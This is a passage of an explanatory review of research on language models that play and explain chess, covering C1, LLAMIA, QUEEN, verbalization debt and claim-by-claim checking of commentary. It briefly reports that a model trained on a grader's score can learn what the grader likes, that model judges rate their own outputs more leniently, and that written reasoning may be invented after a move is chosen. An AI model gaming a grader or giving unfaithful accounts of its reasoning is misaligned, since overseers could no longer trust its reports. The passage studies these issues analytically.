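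C1 learned to reproduce these texts from the position, a list of the pieces and the legal moves, without the hints. The list of legal moves gives only pairs of squares, such as e2e4, with no symbol marking checkmate. C1 then found the correct first move in 40.9 percent of 900 test puzzles. Reinforcement learning on a further 39,600 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for Stockfish's move and 0 for any other, raised this to 48.1 percent. When the researchers gave half credit for a move with the right starting or landing square, accuracy fell to 39.3 percent instead.

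| Model | First move correct | Average length of answer, in tokens (words or parts of words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 12,193 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 3,182 |
| C1 | 48.1% | 178 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, the teacher | 40.8% | 6,418 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% | 3,227 |

Tang and colleagues' small model, C1, outperformed its teacher model, but it also learned from Stockfish, which supplied every solution. More impressively, C1 solved nearly half the puzzles with very short answers. That score isn't directly comparable with Hwang and colleagues' 25 to 30 percent, because their models had to find every move of the solution and C1 only the first. Still, reinforcement learning now added a clear 7.2 points to the imitation stage's score. The imitation stage depended heavily on the number of examples, reaching only 20.1 percent with about 8,000 texts and 29.7 percent with 16,000.

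In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues tested C1 in 32 full games against eight engines of different strengths, and it lost them all. They also tested it on 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, counting a move as a mistake if it lowered the winning chances by at least 10 percent by Stockfish's estimate. C1 avoided a mistake in 38.8 percent of the positions. If that rate held independently for every move, its chance of playing ten moves in a row without a mistake would be about one in 13,000.

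Tang and colleagues trained C1 only on puzzles and made no claim about whole games. Most positions in a game are more like the one with the quiet knight move to f1, and a model that looks for a sacrifice in them will soon lose material.

### What feigned discovery explains

In the earlier position, White wins by capturing the queen on d6. Given Stockfish's line, a teacher model might write that only the rook on d8 guards Black's queen and that recapturing with it allows mate on e8. A reader can check every step on the board, and the explanation is a sound justification whether or not the model knew the solution beforehand.

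The principal variation is only the line that remains after Stockfish's search has rejected everything else, so it does not record how Stockfish found the move. Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as representing Stockfish's reasoning process, and their method as capturing that process in full. They left out the lines for the second-best and third-best moves because including them lowered accuracy from 20.1 to 17.6 percent. If a text explains why some other capture fails, that explanation comes from Gemini, and Stockfish's line does not directly support it.

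The text also does not show how Gemini found the move, because Gemini received it in the prompt. Without the answer, Gemini, the teacher model, solves about 41 percent of the test puzzles, so it probably could not have found most of the solutions it describes discovering. At the decisive point, such a text may switch to the right square without any reason that a solver could have had at that moment, and a student model that imitates the text learns to do the same.

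Tang and colleagues have a reasonable case for writing the texts this way. A writer who starts from a known answer tends to assert that the move is good and then list its virtues. That is little use to C1, which has to start from the board without the answer. Tang and colleagues also warn that the teacher will just repeat the moves if it follows the line too closely, and make things up if it explores too freely. The instruction to write as if it didn't know the answer is meant to produce exploration, and the hidden line guides that exploration to a correct result. Good textbook authors do something similar when they lead readers to a known solution by steps the readers could have taken.

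They tested the instruction by removing it. With about 8,000 training texts, C1's accuracy was 20.1 percent with feigned discovery and 16.3 percent without. The difference is about 34 puzzles out of 900, or roughly two standard errors, so the instruction probably helps. The test measures how often the student finds the right move, but not whether the sentences before the move are true.

The pretence is only in the training texts. When C1 solves a new puzzle, it is not given the solution, and it writes its analysis before naming a move. The analysis could therefore help produce the move, but the reinforcement learning did not require this, because it rewarded only the move. Tang and colleagues suspect that on hard puzzles the texts may not reflect the logic of the solution. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on beginner puzzles from 51 to 65 percent but lowered it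 on expert puzzles from 26 to 22 percent, and that extra training on hard puzzles gained only 1.1 points. The drop on expert puzzles is four puzzles out of 100 and could easily be chance. The gain from hard puzzles may be small simply because a model that rarely finds the solution rarely earns a reward to learn from.

### General language models at the board

The strongest general language models now play reasonable chess without an engine's help. The latest ratings come from games Bhaskar and colleagues ran in October 2026, with each model playing 32 at a high reasoning setting. The researchers fitted the ratings to the Lichess blitz scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 and the median FIDE Master, a lower title, 2470.

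| Model | Estimated rating | Recommended move is not a mistake | Whole predicted line is free of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% |

The percentages refer to the same 1,000 ordinary positions on which C1 scored 38.8 percent. A rating based on only 32 games has a standard error of at least about 60 points, so Gemini's lead over Sol may be luck. Both are clearly far below a grandmaster. A player rated 2201 can expect about 5 percent of the points against one rated 2730.

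This is still a large advance in a short time. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 56 percent of the checkmate-in-one puzzles that Kim and colleagues gave it. The other three language models solved less than 12 percent, including one that other researchers had trained specifically on chess texts.

Because these models reason in words before they move, their text more plausibly explains what caused the move than a comment on Stockfish's move does. A model produces each new word from all the words before it, so what it has written about a candidate move can influence its choice, whereas a commentator that receives Stockfish's move in the prompt has no influence on that choice. Longer reasoning also seems to help. In Tang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 solved twice as many puzzles as GPT-5 Chat, which wrote less than a tenth as much, although the two models may differ in other ways.

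But although a model's text can influence its move, it may not have decided the move. The small model that called checkmate risky and played it anyway gave a reason that contradicted its choice. The mismatch could be harder to see in a stronger model, which might settle on a familiar-looking move in its activations and then write an analysis that supports it. Researchers can test for this by applying the idea of activation patching to the written reasoning. They change one step, for instance by stating that a rook no longer guards the queen, and see whether the model changes its move. Readers may not have the original reasoning to test, however. Hwang and colleagues, for example, collected only o3's final answers and summaries of its reasoning.

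Here too, a causal account of a move has to be judged separately from a justification for it. When Gemini or Sol recommends an acceptable move in an ordinary position, the line it predicts in support contains a later mistake about three times in ten. Such a line is a poor justification, but it may still be what led the model to the move, since a player can choose a good move because of a miscalculation.

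A coach who wants reasons for the strongest move can give Gemini the one that Stockfish chose. This makes the recommendation much better, but Gemini's words play no part in choosing it. If Gemini chooses the move, its words may well influence the choice, but they explain the play of a much weaker player. Two systems from 2026, QUEEN and LLAMIA, are designed to reduce this conflict by connecting a language model directly to the activations of a chess network. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697 in the same series of games.

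## Language models connected to the network's activations

A commentary program that gets Leela's output as text usually receives a score, a few recommended moves and perhaps a line of play. Leela's network computes far more than that for each position, including the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues traced to squares such as h4. LLAMIA and QUEEN give a language model access to more of these computations.

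### LLAMIA: 32 extra tokens

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, September 2026) presents LLAMIA, which joins Qwen3, a general language model, to a 15-layer Leela transformer.

A language model first converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, 5,120 in the largest version of LLAMIA. It can therefore also process lists that don't come from text. LLAMIA takes 1,024 activations from Leela's second-to-last layer, and a small converter network turns them into 32 lists of the length the language model needs. The program inserts these lists after the text as if they were tokens, although they don't correspond to any words.

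At first the 32 lists are meaningless to the language model. In the first training stage, Harini and colleagues therefore kept both Leela and the language model fixed and trained only the converter, on about five million positions. The language model received the 32 tokens with a question, such as what the legal moves are or who stands better, and the training minimised

−log P(correct answer | 32 tokens, question)

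This loss is 1.61 when the language model gives the correct answer a probability of 20 percent, and 0.22 when the probability is 80 percent. Because the language model can't change, the loss falls only if the converter produces lists that the model can already use.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on the tasks that LLAMIA is meant to do, such as commenting on a game. It adjusts the language model and the converter together, while Leela stays fixed.

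LLAMIA can call Leela while it writes, including about positions that are not on the board. If a user asks why a knight capture was a blunder, LLAMIA can play the capture on an internal board, call Leela, and receive 32 new tokens for the resulting position. It can then take the move back, try another, and compare the results. Each call also returns about 150 tokens of ordinary text, typically with Leela's top moves, their probabilities and their values.

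### Verbalization debt

Harini and colleagues trained a second version, LLAMIA-Verb, that gets this text but not the 32 tokens. Both versions have the same language model, Leela network, tools, rewards and reinforcement learning. The verbalization debt on a task is the difference between their scores:

debt = score with text and activations − score with text only

They tested it on six tasks. In two, the model predicts the move that a human of a given rating would play, first in ordinary online games and then in less familiar ones, such as games between top grandmasters. In another two, it ranks puzzles, either by difficulty or by how much Lichess users liked them. In the last two, it explains a single move or comments on a whole game.

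| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and activations | Debt | Debt with smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moves, ordinary games | Percent matched | 45 | 53 | 8 | 9 |
| Human moves, unfamiliar games | Percent matched | 39 | 49 | 10 | 9 |
| Puzzle difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Puzzle popularity | Rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Explaining a move | Word overlap with human comments, out of 100 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 |
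| Commenting on a game | Grade from GPT-4o, 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The scores are for a language model with 14 billion parameters, except in the last column, which is for one with four billion. The paper's detailed tables give LLAMIA different scores of 57 percent for unfamiliar games, 0.67 for difficulty and 50.3 for explaining a move, but it still leads by a wide margin. Using a larger language model did not reduce the debt much on any task and increased it on most. The smallest LLAMIA outscored the largest text-only version on all six tasks.

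Further controls make it likely that the gain comes from Leela's activations. When Harini and colleagues filled the 32 places with the output of a board-reading network that doesn't play chess, the commentary scored 0.29, below the text-only version. When they swapped eight of the 32 tokens for tokens from unrelated positions during training, the popularity correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.38. A version that received the 32 tokens without the text did nearly as well as the full system.

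The two versions also used Leela differently. GPT-4o sorted 500 attempts per task by how the model had used the engine. The text-only version adopted Leela's top recommendation in 62 to 76 percent of attempts on each task. When LLAMIA commented on games, it most often tried a hypothetical move and compared the two positions, which it did in 40 percent of attempts. It also called Leela less often, 1.9 times per question compared with 2.9 for the text-only version.

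Harini and colleagues conclude that putting an engine's knowledge into words is a structural bottleneck. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested only one summary of that knowledge. They attribute the large debt on puzzle popularity to the probabilities and values that Leela assigns across many moves, but a program could print all of those numbers. A longer printout, or one that added named concepts as Kim and colleagues did, might reduce the debt.

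The results for the three model sizes also don't show what happens with much stronger language models. GPT-5.1 had no training on these tasks, but with Leela's output as text it scored 0.55 for commentary, well above the trained text-only version's 0.40. A better language model can apparently use the same kind of text better. The exception is puzzle popularity, where GPT-5.1 scored only 0.10.

The source of the information about popularity is also unclear. Harini and colleagues trained a small network on Leela's activations, and its popularity ranking was no better than chance. They take this to mean that the activations contain the information but a language model is needed to extract it. The small network may instead have been too weak, because it predicted only 14 percent of human moves in ordinary games, while Stockfish's first choice matches 39 percent.

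### Go, and twelve chess players

To see whether the method works outside chess, Harini and colleagues connected the same language models to KataGo and trained them on 8,000 Go positions. The models again had to predict human moves, this time those of mid-level (5 kyu) and strong (5 dan) amateurs.

| Model | 5 kyu | 5 dan |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, 14 billion parameters | 13% | 19% |
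| With KataGo's output as text | 36% | 39% |
| With KataGo's activations as well | 48% | 50% |
| KataGo's own network for imitating humans | 46% | 50% |

The shortfall is 12 and 11 points here, and 8 or 9 with the smaller language models. The connection therefore also works with another game and engine. It is still unknown whether it improves explanations of Go moves, because the Go model was trained and tested only on choosing moves.

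For chess commentary, GPT-4o's grade was both the training reward and the test score, and a model trained this way can learn what the grader likes. Human judgments provide a separate check. Twelve chess players, all rated at least 1700, compared comments by LLAMIA and the text-only version on the same 15 positions without knowing which was which. They preferred LLAMIA's comment in 130 of the 180 judgments (72.2 percent) and the text-only version's in 32, and had no preference in the other 18.

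All 12 players read the same 15 pairs of comments, so their 180 judgments are not independent. But the margin of 130 to 32 is large enough that players probably preferred LLAMIA's comments in general.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the players gave LLAMIA 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight, compared with 3.2 and 2.5 for the text-only version. Harini and colleagues see the wider gap in insight as a sign that putting information into words preserves facts about the board but loses the reasons for a move. This is possible, but the players rated insight by whether a comment revealed something non-obvious, so a false reason can score well if the reader doesn't notice that it is false.

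The players also read single comments and then estimated who stood better, on a seven-point scale. In simple positions, their estimates agreed with Stockfish's about equally well whether the comment came from LLAMIA or the text-only version. In complex positions, of which there were only five, the correlation with Stockfish was 0.69 after LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 after the text-only version's and 0.15 without any comment. The text-only version could also get Leela's evaluation as a number, and a comment repeating that number would have helped the players a good deal. Its low correlation is therefore due at least as much to poor use of the text available to it as to the limits of text.

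### QUEEN: a bridge from every layer

QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues presented in October, has a much wider connection. Its language model, SmolLM3, has three billion parameters, and its chess network is a newer Leela transformer. A bridge of about 470 million parameters joins them.

LLAMIA gets a condensed version of one layer. QUEEN's bridge gives the language model access to Leela's activations for all 64 squares at 16 stages, from the first layers to the last. It consists of 16 extra blocks, one before every second layer of the language model up to the 31st. Early stages of Leela feed early layers of the language model, and late stages feed late ones. In each block, the model computes weights for the 64 squares, depending on what it is writing, and adds up the squares' activations with those weights. This is called cross-attention. If h is the language model's current list of activations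 and E holds Leela's, the block computes

h′ = h + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(h, E)

The number α starts at zero, so tanh(α) is also zero and the language model initially works as if the bridge were not there. As training changes α, the block gradually adds more of the cross-attention's output. At α = 0.5, for instance, it adds 46 percent.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried a design closer to LLAMIA's, which converts the activations into 64 extra tokens at the start of the input. With SmolLM3, this design did about as well as their other one on questions about the current board. It did slightly worse on the hardest questions about future boards, answering 93.2 percent correctly against 96.1 percent.

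Those questions were part of a curriculum that trained the bridge to convey facts about the board. The first stage covers the placement of pieces, such as which piece is on a given square. The second covers what can happen next, such as which captures are possible, which pieces attack a square, or whether the king is in checkmate. The third and fourth stages repeat these two kinds of question for future positions. Each stage includes some earlier questions so that the model does not forget the answers.

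Leela and the language model stayed fixed during this phase, apart from the language model's embeddings for some new tokens. Afterwards the system correctly answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions about where pieces stand, even for future positions. Hwang and colleagues' models could not describe a board after five moves at all, so the curriculum gave the system an ability that those models lacked.

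### Seven rounds of merged explanations

To teach QUEEN to analyse positions, Bhaskar and colleagues first asked GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, to analyse 15,000 of them, at a cost of about $650. They kept 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and, according to Stockfish, lost at most 10 percentage points of winning chances. Training on these produced the first-stage model, PAWN-1. Seven rounds of further training turned it into QUEEN.

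Each round starts from several hundred thousand positions taken from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish. For each position, the procedure is as follows:

1. The current model analyses the position and names three promising moves. If all three lose at least 5 percentage points of winning chances, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The program plays each of the three moves, and the model analyses the three new positions separately.
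3. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, or its evaluation is more than 10 points away from Stockfish's, the program abandons the original position and starts again from the one the model misjudged. It gives up after five attempts.
4. The program cuts each line of play just before its first illegal move or mistake, as judged by Stockfish. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then merges the three analyses into an explanation of the original position, with instructions not to add any chess ideas of its own.
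5. Stockfish's evaluation replaces the number in the merged text.
6. The program compares the new line with the one in the model's first analysis, at the first move where they differ. It keeps the text only if Stockfish rates the new move higher.

The model then trains on the remaining texts, between 150,000 and 283,000 per round, and the next round begins with the improved model.

The recommended move in the merged text follows a simple rule. If V(s) is the evaluation of position s for the side to move, and sₐ is the position after move a, then

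V(s) = max over a of −V(sₐ)

Suppose the three new positions score +0.3, −0.6 and +0.1 for the opponent. For the player, the moves are worth −0.3, +0.6 and −0.1, so the second is best. It becomes the recommended move in the merged explanation, followed by the line of play from the analysis of the resulting position. This is Shannon's method of scoring a tree, applied one ply deep, with a page of text attached to each position.

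Like AlphaZero's loop, the procedure trains the model on the results of a search and then searches again with the improved model. QUEEN's search covers only three positions, while AlphaZero's runs 800 simulations. But each round can build on analyses that contain the results of earlier rounds, so what the model learns about one position can spread back to the positions before it.

The main difference is that AlphaZero learned from the rules of chess and the results of its own games, whereas QUEEN's procedure uses Stockfish for corrections at almost every step. Stockfish filters the first examples, supplies missing moves, rejects faulty analyses, cuts lines short, sets the evaluations and selects the texts to keep, so it is misleading to call QUEEN self-taught. Because Stockfish checks only moves and numbers, an analysis that describes a knight on a poor square as a strong outpost can pass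 through all six steps and into the next round's training data.

### Ratings, puzzles and the 514 figure

QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 after the first stage to 2697 after the seventh round:

| Stage | Rating |
|---|---|
| PAWN-1, before the rounds | 1782 |
| Round 1 | 2024 |
| Round 2 | 2187 |
| Round 3 | 2346 |
| Round 4 | 2539 |
| Round 5 | 2434 |
| Round 6 | 2559 |
| Round 7, QUEEN | 2697 |

Each rating is based on 32 games. The drop in round 5 could be due to chance, but the rise of 915 points is too large for that. QUEEN's rating is just below the median grandmaster's on Lichess and almost 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. QUEEN played only engines, not humans: Stockfish with four different search limits, and four weaker networks run in Leela's program.

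On 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN's lead depends on how much of the solution counts.

| Model | First move is not a mistake | Whole line is free of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% |

QUEEN is clearly better at finding the first move, but its lead over Gemini for whole lines is only 1.9 points, which could be chance. When QUEEN's first move is sound, the rest of its line is also free of mistakes about 75 percent of the time, against 81 percent for Gemini and 79 for Sol. This may be partly because QUEEN gets the first move right in harder puzzles. The difference also fits the way QUEEN works. Leela's activations describe the position on the board and point strongly to a good first move, but QUEEN, unlike LLAMIA, has to work out the later positions without consulting Leela again.

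The same contrast appears in ordinary positions. QUEEN's recommended move is acceptable in 97.1 percent of them, but the whole line it gives to support the move is free of mistakes in only 66.6 percent.

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained two models with parts removed to test the effect. One had a written list of the pieces and their squares in place of Leela's network, and the other used Leela but not the curriculum. Training for both stopped at the first stage, so PAWN-1 is the model to compare them with.

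| First-stage model | Rating | Puzzles where the first move is not a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| PAWN-1 | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Trained without Leela | 514 | 9.7% |
| Trained without the curriculum | 514 | 1.3% |

The model rated 514 in this test was a separate model that never had Leela's network and never went through the seven rounds. The news site Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) mistakenly treats it as QUEEN without the engine, subtracting 514 from 2697 to conclude that removing the engine lowers QUEEN's rating by 2,183 points. The 514 is also little more than a label for a player that scored no points: the model lost every game, and C1, which also lost all its games, received the same rating. The test shows that Leela's network was essential for a good start, but not how strong a model without it would have become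 after seven rounds, or how the finished QUEEN would play with the bridge disconnected.

Novaknown is right that the comparison with Gemini and Sol is uneven, because QUEEN has a chess network inside it and they don't. The network alone is rated 2987, 290 points above QUEEN, which gives it an expected score of about 84 percent against QUEEN. Bhaskar and colleagues describe this gap as a form of verbalization debt. Harini and colleagues measured something different, since QUEEN receives activations and has no text-only counterpart. The 290 points include everything lost between Leela's activations and QUEEN's move, whether through the bridge, the small language model or the training texts.

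### Sound moves with invented motifs

Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, on a high reasoning setting, grade the explanations from 1 to 5 on structural coherence, which covers the moves and lines discussed, and conceptual coherence, which covers the ideas, such as whether a move that the text calls a fork really attacks two pieces.

| Model | Structural coherence | Conceptual coherence | Fluency |
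|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The grading instructions define a 3 for conceptual coherence as text that is generally right but contains serious false motifs, and a 2 as text whose ideas are mostly false. QUEEN scored 2.76. Luna, whose rating is 875 points lower, scored slightly higher.

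The example that Bhaskar and colleagues print contains a basic error. QUEEN recommends moving the queen to c2, a reasonable move, and gives a line with several alternatives, but it also describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square. Black's knights start on b8 and g8, so this one must have moved at least twice. The mistake hardly affects the recommendation, but it would mislead a student reading the text to learn about development.

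Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that false motifs survive the merging of explanations and accumulate over the rounds. This is plausible because Stockfish corrects only the moves, leaving errors in the ideas uncorrected. But the scores cover only the finished model, so we can't tell from them whether conceptual coherence fell from round to round or was low from the start. Grading the texts of all eight models would answer this.

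The choice of judge is another problem, because Sol graded the results after writing the analyses that PAWN-1 learned from and competing in the comparison itself. It gave itself the highest marks for conceptual coherence and fluency. A judge may give higher marks to writing like its own, which would inflate Sol's marks and perhaps QUEEN's, since QUEEN learned from Sol's texts. Sol put Gemini slightly ahead of itself on structure, but there it had Stockfish's lines and a list of mistakes to check against, which it lacked when grading the ideas. QUEEN's low mark is still believable, because a bias towards Sol's style would if anything have raised it compared with Gemini's, but the exact distance from Sol's 3.61 means little without human judges.

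Bhaskar and colleagues also replaced Sol's examples with texts from fixed templates. These describe how each move changes the terms of Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, and they include plausible human mistakes with their refutations. The resulting model was stronger at every stage they tested. Its rating started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 1782 and 2346 for the version that used Sol's examples. They conclude that a leading language model is not strictly necessary for learning to write high-quality explanations. The ratings show that one is not needed for strong moves, but supporting the claim about explanations would require coherence scores for the template version.

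### Whether the text gives Leela's reasons

QUEEN and LLAMIA have access to the activations that produce Leela's move, but nothing in their training favours correct reports of what caused it. Without that, a model does not learn to report causes. LLAMIA's rewards depend on human moves, puzzle ratings and the quality of comments, mostly about moves that humans played. QUEEN learns from texts that recommend good moves.

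Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN copies the move that Leela's policy prefers and then makes up an explanation. They used 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were within 3 percentage points of the best.

| QUEEN's move | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| Leela's first choice | 46.2% |
| Another of Leela's top five | 39.1% |
| Outside Leela's top five | 14.7% |

QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 percent of the positions. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that QUEEN uses Leela's activations to select its own moves rather than simply reproducing Leela's policy.

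QUEEN's text can't be an account of Leela's choice in general, because in more than half of these positions it supports a move that Leela would not have played. This disagreement is much weaker evidence about how QUEEN chooses. If Leela gives one move a probability of 31 percent and another 29, a slightly inaccurate copy of its policy could easily reverse them, which would count as disagreement. The test used the kind of position where such reversals are most likely. Picking at random among five good moves would match Leela's first choice 20 percent of the time, so QUEEN's 46.2 percent still suggests that Leela's policy strongly influences its choices. The 14.7 percent of choices outside Leela's top five are the best sign that QUEEN differs from Leela for reasons other than copying errors, perhaps because of what it learned from Stockfish's corrections. It would help to know how often a network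 trained only to copy Leela's policy disagrees with it on the same positions.

QUEEN can make up an explanation afterwards even for a move it chose entirely by itself. It writes its analysis before it fills in the field for the best move, so the text could influence the choice. In the printed example, however, the second paragraph names the queen move as best before the text discusses any alternatives, so its objections to a pawn advance in the centre came too late to affect the choice.

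The training texts have the same order because, when Qwen merges three analyses, the comparison has already been made and the program has supplied the move to recommend. Such a text is a fair summary of a small search that the program carried out. QUEEN learns to write such texts in one go, without first analysing the three positions separately. When it explains that one move is better than another because of what follows, it may be making that comparison internally, or it may have recognised the better move and be writing the sort of comparison that usually goes with it.

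Researchers could test whether QUEEN's explanations depend on the same information as its moves by changing Leela's activations, as they have done with Leela alone. In the puzzle where a knight sacrifice on g6 prepares a rook's checkmate on h4, they could overwrite the activations for h4 before the bridge passes them on. If QUEEN then stopped recommending the sacrifice and no longer mentioned the rook, its text would depend on the same information as the move. If the recommendation changed but the text still described checkmate on h4, the explanation would depend on something other than those activations.

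## Whether the explanations are true and whether they help

GPT-5.6 Sol graded QUEEN's explanations, but its grades are of little use if it can't tell true statements about a position from false ones. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that depend less on a judge's opinion, such as checking a comment against the board or giving it to a player to see whether the player finds better moves. They would have to change something inside the engine to find out whether a comment names the cause of the engine's move.

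### Checking a comment claim by claim

*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) checks comments with a procedure called ACT-Eval. A language model, GPT-5.4, splits each comment into claims, and each claim into sub-claims small enough to check separately. It then checks the sub-claims using small programs that list legal moves or the squares a piece attacks, play out a line, or get an evaluation from Stockfish. Finally, it compares the comment with a list of ideas drawn from expert annotations of the same move.

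In one example, a queen moves from b1 to e4. According to the comment, this puts the queen in the centre, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. The first sub-claim is true, since e4 is a central square. The second is false, since b4 isn't on the tool's list of squares the queen attacks. The queen and bishop are on the same row, so another piece must stand between them. The third is also false, because a pawn on e5 blocks the file. Although one sub-claim is true, ACT-Eval counts the whole claim as wrong.

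Hebbar and colleagues asked six language models to explain 325 moves to an intermediate player. They took 75 moves from a textbook that comments on every move and 50 from annotated games of the 2026 Candidates Tournament, and had expert ideas for all 125. The other 200 come from positions where humans often go wrong, and half are the typical mistake and half the best move. Four of the models wrote one set of comments without the chess tools and another with them.

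| Model | False sub-claims without tools | With tools | Expert ideas covered without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | 13.9% | – |

The tools helped every model that had them, but the improvement looks smaller when counted by whole claims. GPT-5.4's share of fully correct claims rose only from 53.9 to 59.4 percent, and Gemini's stayed at 74 percent. If a claim has five parts and each is true 90.8 percent of the time, all five are true about 62 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 may also have put more facts in each claim once it could look them up.

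The models had to explain every move they were given, including bad ones. Stockfish rated 265 of the moves as clearly good or clearly bad, and 41 of these were mistakes or blunders. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only five of them were among the 41. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41. Hebbar and colleagues point out that the result with tools mainly shows that the model can use Stockfish's verdict.

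### A true comment can miss the point

Covering the ideas an expert would mention is harder. Even Gemini with tools left out about four in ten of them. In one position, Black's queen gives check on h4, and White's king has to go to g1. Black's rook then takes a bishop on g2 with check. The capture uncovers an attack by Black's queen on White's undefended queen, which Black then wins. One comment covered both expert ideas by naming the forced king move and the rook capture. Another described the queen and rook as a decisive attack on an exposed king but didn't mention the capture.

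Hebbar and colleagues call the individual statements in the weaker comment factually defensible. But one of them describes a queen check on h2 as a threat after the king goes to g1, where White's king would take the unprotected queen. ACT-Eval can pass such a statement because the judge's instructions are to accept a claimed threat as long as the threatened move is legal. ACT-Eval also leaves out purely strategic claims that the tools can't check. A comment with a low error rate therefore contains few demonstrable errors about the board, but its reasons may still be bad.

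Human players found errors that ACT-Eval had missed. Four players with Lichess ratings between 1800 and 2200 judged 50 claims without knowing its verdicts. They agreed with 83 to 94 percent of its "wrong" verdicts but only 14 to 57 percent of its "right" verdicts. The low figures are rough, because the sample had only 15 "right" verdicts and Hebbar and colleagues counted "mostly correct" as wrong. Still, the true error rates are probably higher than those in the table.

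The tools gave correct answers in the cases that Hebbar and colleagues examined, but GPT-5.4 sometimes misread those answers. One comment stated that after a black knight went to c6, White could not prevent it from going on to b4. GPT-5.4 tried several white moves and found that the knight could still go to b4. This supported the claim, but GPT-5.4 took it as evidence against the claim and rejected it.

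GPT-5.4 was also judging its own comments. When Gemini repeated the judging on 225 positions, the three models that both had judged kept the same ranking, but each judge found fewer errors in its own model's comments than the other judge did. The error rate for GPT-5.4's comments was 9.5 percent when GPT-5.4 judged them and 12.8 percent when Gemini did. For Gemini's comments, it was 3.2 percent when Gemini judged them and 7.5 percent when GPT-5.4 did.

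### When a language model only gives a grade

A language model is a much worse judge when it has no tools and does not assess each claim separately. Hebbar and colleagues tested a language-model judge that Kim and colleagues had built for chess commentary. It receives a human comment and Stockfish's analysis, and grades from 1 to 5. It gave 4.9 to a comment that covered none of the expert ideas and made three main claims, two of them false.

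The older judge often gave high scores to inaccurate comments. ACT-Eval found that at least half of the sub-claims were wrong in 264 of 500 comments. Of those 264, the older judge gave 39.8 percent at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, and 25 percent at least 4 out of 5 for completeness. The high relevance scores are partly due to the question, because a false statement can still be relevant to a move. But a comment that is at least half wrong can't cover the important points of a position well, so it shouldn't score highly for completeness.

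Tools made a large difference to GPT-5.4 as a judge. Of 29 claims that all four human players had confidently called wrong, it missed 21 percent with tools and 48 percent without them. This is a reason to be careful with the grades for commentary in studies such as that of Harini and colleagues, where a language model also did the grading. A high grade may reflect a well-written comment on the right topic rather than an accurate one.

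### Reasons that also hold in nearby positions

A comment can be true and mention an important feature without explaining why one move is better than another. Press and Golubev test for this with positions that a language model hasn't seen. Starting from a position in a master game, Stockfish plays several lines that begin with the best move and keep its advantage, and several that begin with a weaker move. It also produces "nearby negatives", which start with the best move but lose the advantage through a later error. The model is given four positions from each of the first two kinds of line and writes a reason as a small program, which should return true for any board where the advantage is present and false for any board where it isn't.

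Press and Golubev calculate the share of correct answers separately for new positions with the advantage, new positions after the weaker move, and nearby negatives, and use the lowest share as the score. One model, Fable 5, proposed that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. This fitted the examples but was also true of every nearby negative, so it scored zero. Over 100 starting positions, Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2 percent and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, 17.3 percent.

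Press and Golubev improved on this with BinProp. A language model generates general chess ideas, again as small programs, and BinProp keeps those that are true more often in 100,000 better positions than in 100,000 worse ones. Being ahead in material, for instance, is true of 61.5 percent of the better positions and 5.5 percent of the worse ones. To explain a move, BinProp picks ideas that are generally useful and also fit the example positions. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6 percent, the highest of all.

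That is still a low score. A program that tossed a coin for each position would average about 35 percent, since each of the three shares would be around half and the lowest somewhat less. BinProp's reasons avoid many irrelevant details, but they don't reliably identify what makes the best move better.

Fifteen titled players compared explanations produced with and without BinProp. They preferred the ones produced with BinProp in 59.9 percent of 232 choices. The 95 percent confidence interval, from 48.5 to 70.9, includes 50 percent, so the players may have had no real preference. Two players who answered the same question agreed only 63 percent of the time.

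### Turning a strategy into advice

Researchers can measure how well players do with an explanation instead of asking which explanation they like. Cui and colleagues did this with chess puzzles. They wanted to describe a strategy, which has to cover what to do after each of the opponent's possible replies.

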